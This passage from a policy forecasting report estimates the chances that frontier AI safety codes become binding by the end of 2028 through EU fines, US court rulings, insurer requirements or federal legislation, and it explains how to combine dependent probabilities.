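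These cases suggest that hardening within two or three years is possible but unusual, and that it often binds only some of the companies the code was meant to cover. Because few people write histories of forgotten codes, these famous cases probably make hardening look more common than it is.

Published predictions are hard to use because they seldom include numbers. Liu, for example, writes that the voluntary review of unreleased models "may be only the first move in a long process" towards statutes, but gives no date or probability.

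### Five questions for the end of 2028

The ranges below are this report's own estimates, based more on judgment than on data. All have a deadline of 31 December 2028. None of the questions is about state statutes, because California has already made safety frameworks binding by statute.

| Question | What would count | This reference's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will an EU act give the GPAI code general validity? | A binding EU act that applies the code itself to companies that haven't signed it | Under 2% |
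| Will the Commission impose a fine that relies on the code? | A published decision that uses a measure or commitment from the code to find an infringement or set the amount | 15–30% |
| Will a US court use a code as evidence of care? | A judgment after trial or on summary judgment that relies on a frontier AI code, or a developer's own framework, to decide whether the developer took reasonable care | 10–20% |
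| Will a major insurer require a code? | One of the world's fifty largest insurers or reinsurers publicly makes a frontier AI code a condition of cover for a model's developer | 5–15% |
| Will Congress codify the White House accord? | A federal statute that requires frontier developers to have both internal controls and independent outside audits | 10–25% |

General validity is the easiest to forecast, because in July 2026 legislators abolished the Commission's power to grant it. It was unlikely even before then, since the Commission has apparently never used the similar power over codes of conduct that it has had under the EU's data protection law since 2018. A formal proposal to restore the power in the AI Act would be the main reason to raise the estimate.

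Two other outcomes could look similar but would not count. The Commission might still try to replace an inadequate GPAI code with common rules, under the provision reproduced in *Article 56*, but those would be new rules, not the code. The Omnibus also lets the Commission adopt binding rules if a separate voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, mentioned in COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*, proves inadequate.

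The best guide to how long a fine would take is the Commission's record under its other digital laws. It opened investigations of Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and fined both 13 months later. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, against X, took about two years. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and moves at the first pace, it would issue a fine in February 2028, before the deadline. At the second pace, it would do so around January 2029, after the deadline.

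The estimate multiplies three guesses. There is perhaps an 80% chance that the Commission opens formal proceedings in time, a 40% chance that they then lead to a fine by the end of 2028, and a 70% chance that the decision relies on the code:

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.22

The last figure is high because both companies signed the code and the Commission must consider a signatory's commitments when it sets a fine. The middle figure is lower because the Commission might accept new commitments instead, and because OpenAI's breach happened before the power to fine took effect. The Commission also doesn't need to act quickly. Under draft procedural rules, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

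The estimate should rise well above 30% if preliminary findings cite particular measures from the code, and fall to 10% or less if the Commission has opened no case by the middle of 2027. In the letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups urge the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, but their appeal is weak evidence of what officials will do.

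The court question depends mostly on timing. Florida filed its negligence claims against OpenAI in June 2026, and a complicated civil case can take three years to reach trial, though most settle first. A win for California wouldn't count, because its suit is about deception and public nuisance. A ruling that merely lets a negligence claim proceed wouldn't count either, because at that stage the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Such a ruling is much more likely than a judgment, perhaps 50%, and one that discussed a code in detail would be a reason to raise the estimate for a judgment. A broad settlement between OpenAI and the states would be a reason to lower it, as would a law like the one Ball proposes, which would protect certified developers from many of these claims.

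The insurance estimate is low because no insurer is publicly known to require a frontier AI code, and insurers tend to prefer single measures they can check. It would be far higher if any AI standard counted, because an insurance start-up already requires one for AI agents. Illinois's audit reports could help from 2028, but that is late for this deadline. An earlier sign would be a large reinsurer asking developers on its application forms whether they follow the GPAI code. If most insurers apply their new exclusions at renewal, the estimate should fall to the bottom of its range.

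Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some would go well beyond the accord. A draft under negotiation in the Senate would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The House's Great American AI Act is milder. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes it as partly an attempt to codify existing programmes.

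Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when the new Congress meets. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their win makes a safety bill more likely to reach the president, who can veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

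A deal is still possible because Trump and the industry want to pre-empt state laws, and Democrats could demand audits in return. The estimate assumes about a 30% chance that Congress passes any frontier safety statute by the end of 2028, and a slightly better than even chance that such a statute would include both internal controls and outside audits. A bipartisan bill with both, or a statement from Trump that he would sign one, would be a reason to raise the estimate.

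The accord's deadlines could also affect whether Congress passes a law, though their effect is harder to predict. If the companies publish good control standards in January, Congress could codify them, but it may feel less need to act. If several companies miss the deadlines, the argument for a law becomes stronger.

### Why the odds can't simply be added

Suppose three routes have chances of succeeding of 30%, 20% and 10%. The chance that at least one succeeds is their sum, 60%, only if no two can succeed together.

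If the routes are independent, so that success on one says nothing about the others, the calculation starts from the chance that all three fail:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 1 − 0.504 = 0.496

The chance of at least one success is therefore about 50%. Suppose instead that all three routes depend on how bad the next accident is. A moderate accident is enough for the 30% route, a worse one also brings about the 20% route, and only a disaster brings about all three. The less likely routes then never succeed without the most likely one, so the chance of at least one success is 30%.

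The same method works for the five questions. Their central estimates are 1%, 22%, 15%, 10% and 17%, which sum to 65%. The chance that at least one is answered yes is about 51% if the questions are independent and 22% if they overlap completely.

The true figure is probably between those two, perhaps 40%. A serious accident would make a fine, a judgment and a federal statute all more likely, so the outcomes aren't independent. But Brussels, Congress and the courts have different powers and timetables, and one can easily act without the others. Some outcomes would also make others less likely. If Congress required audits and gave the companies that passed them protection from lawsuits, a judgment that used a code as evidence of care would be less likely.
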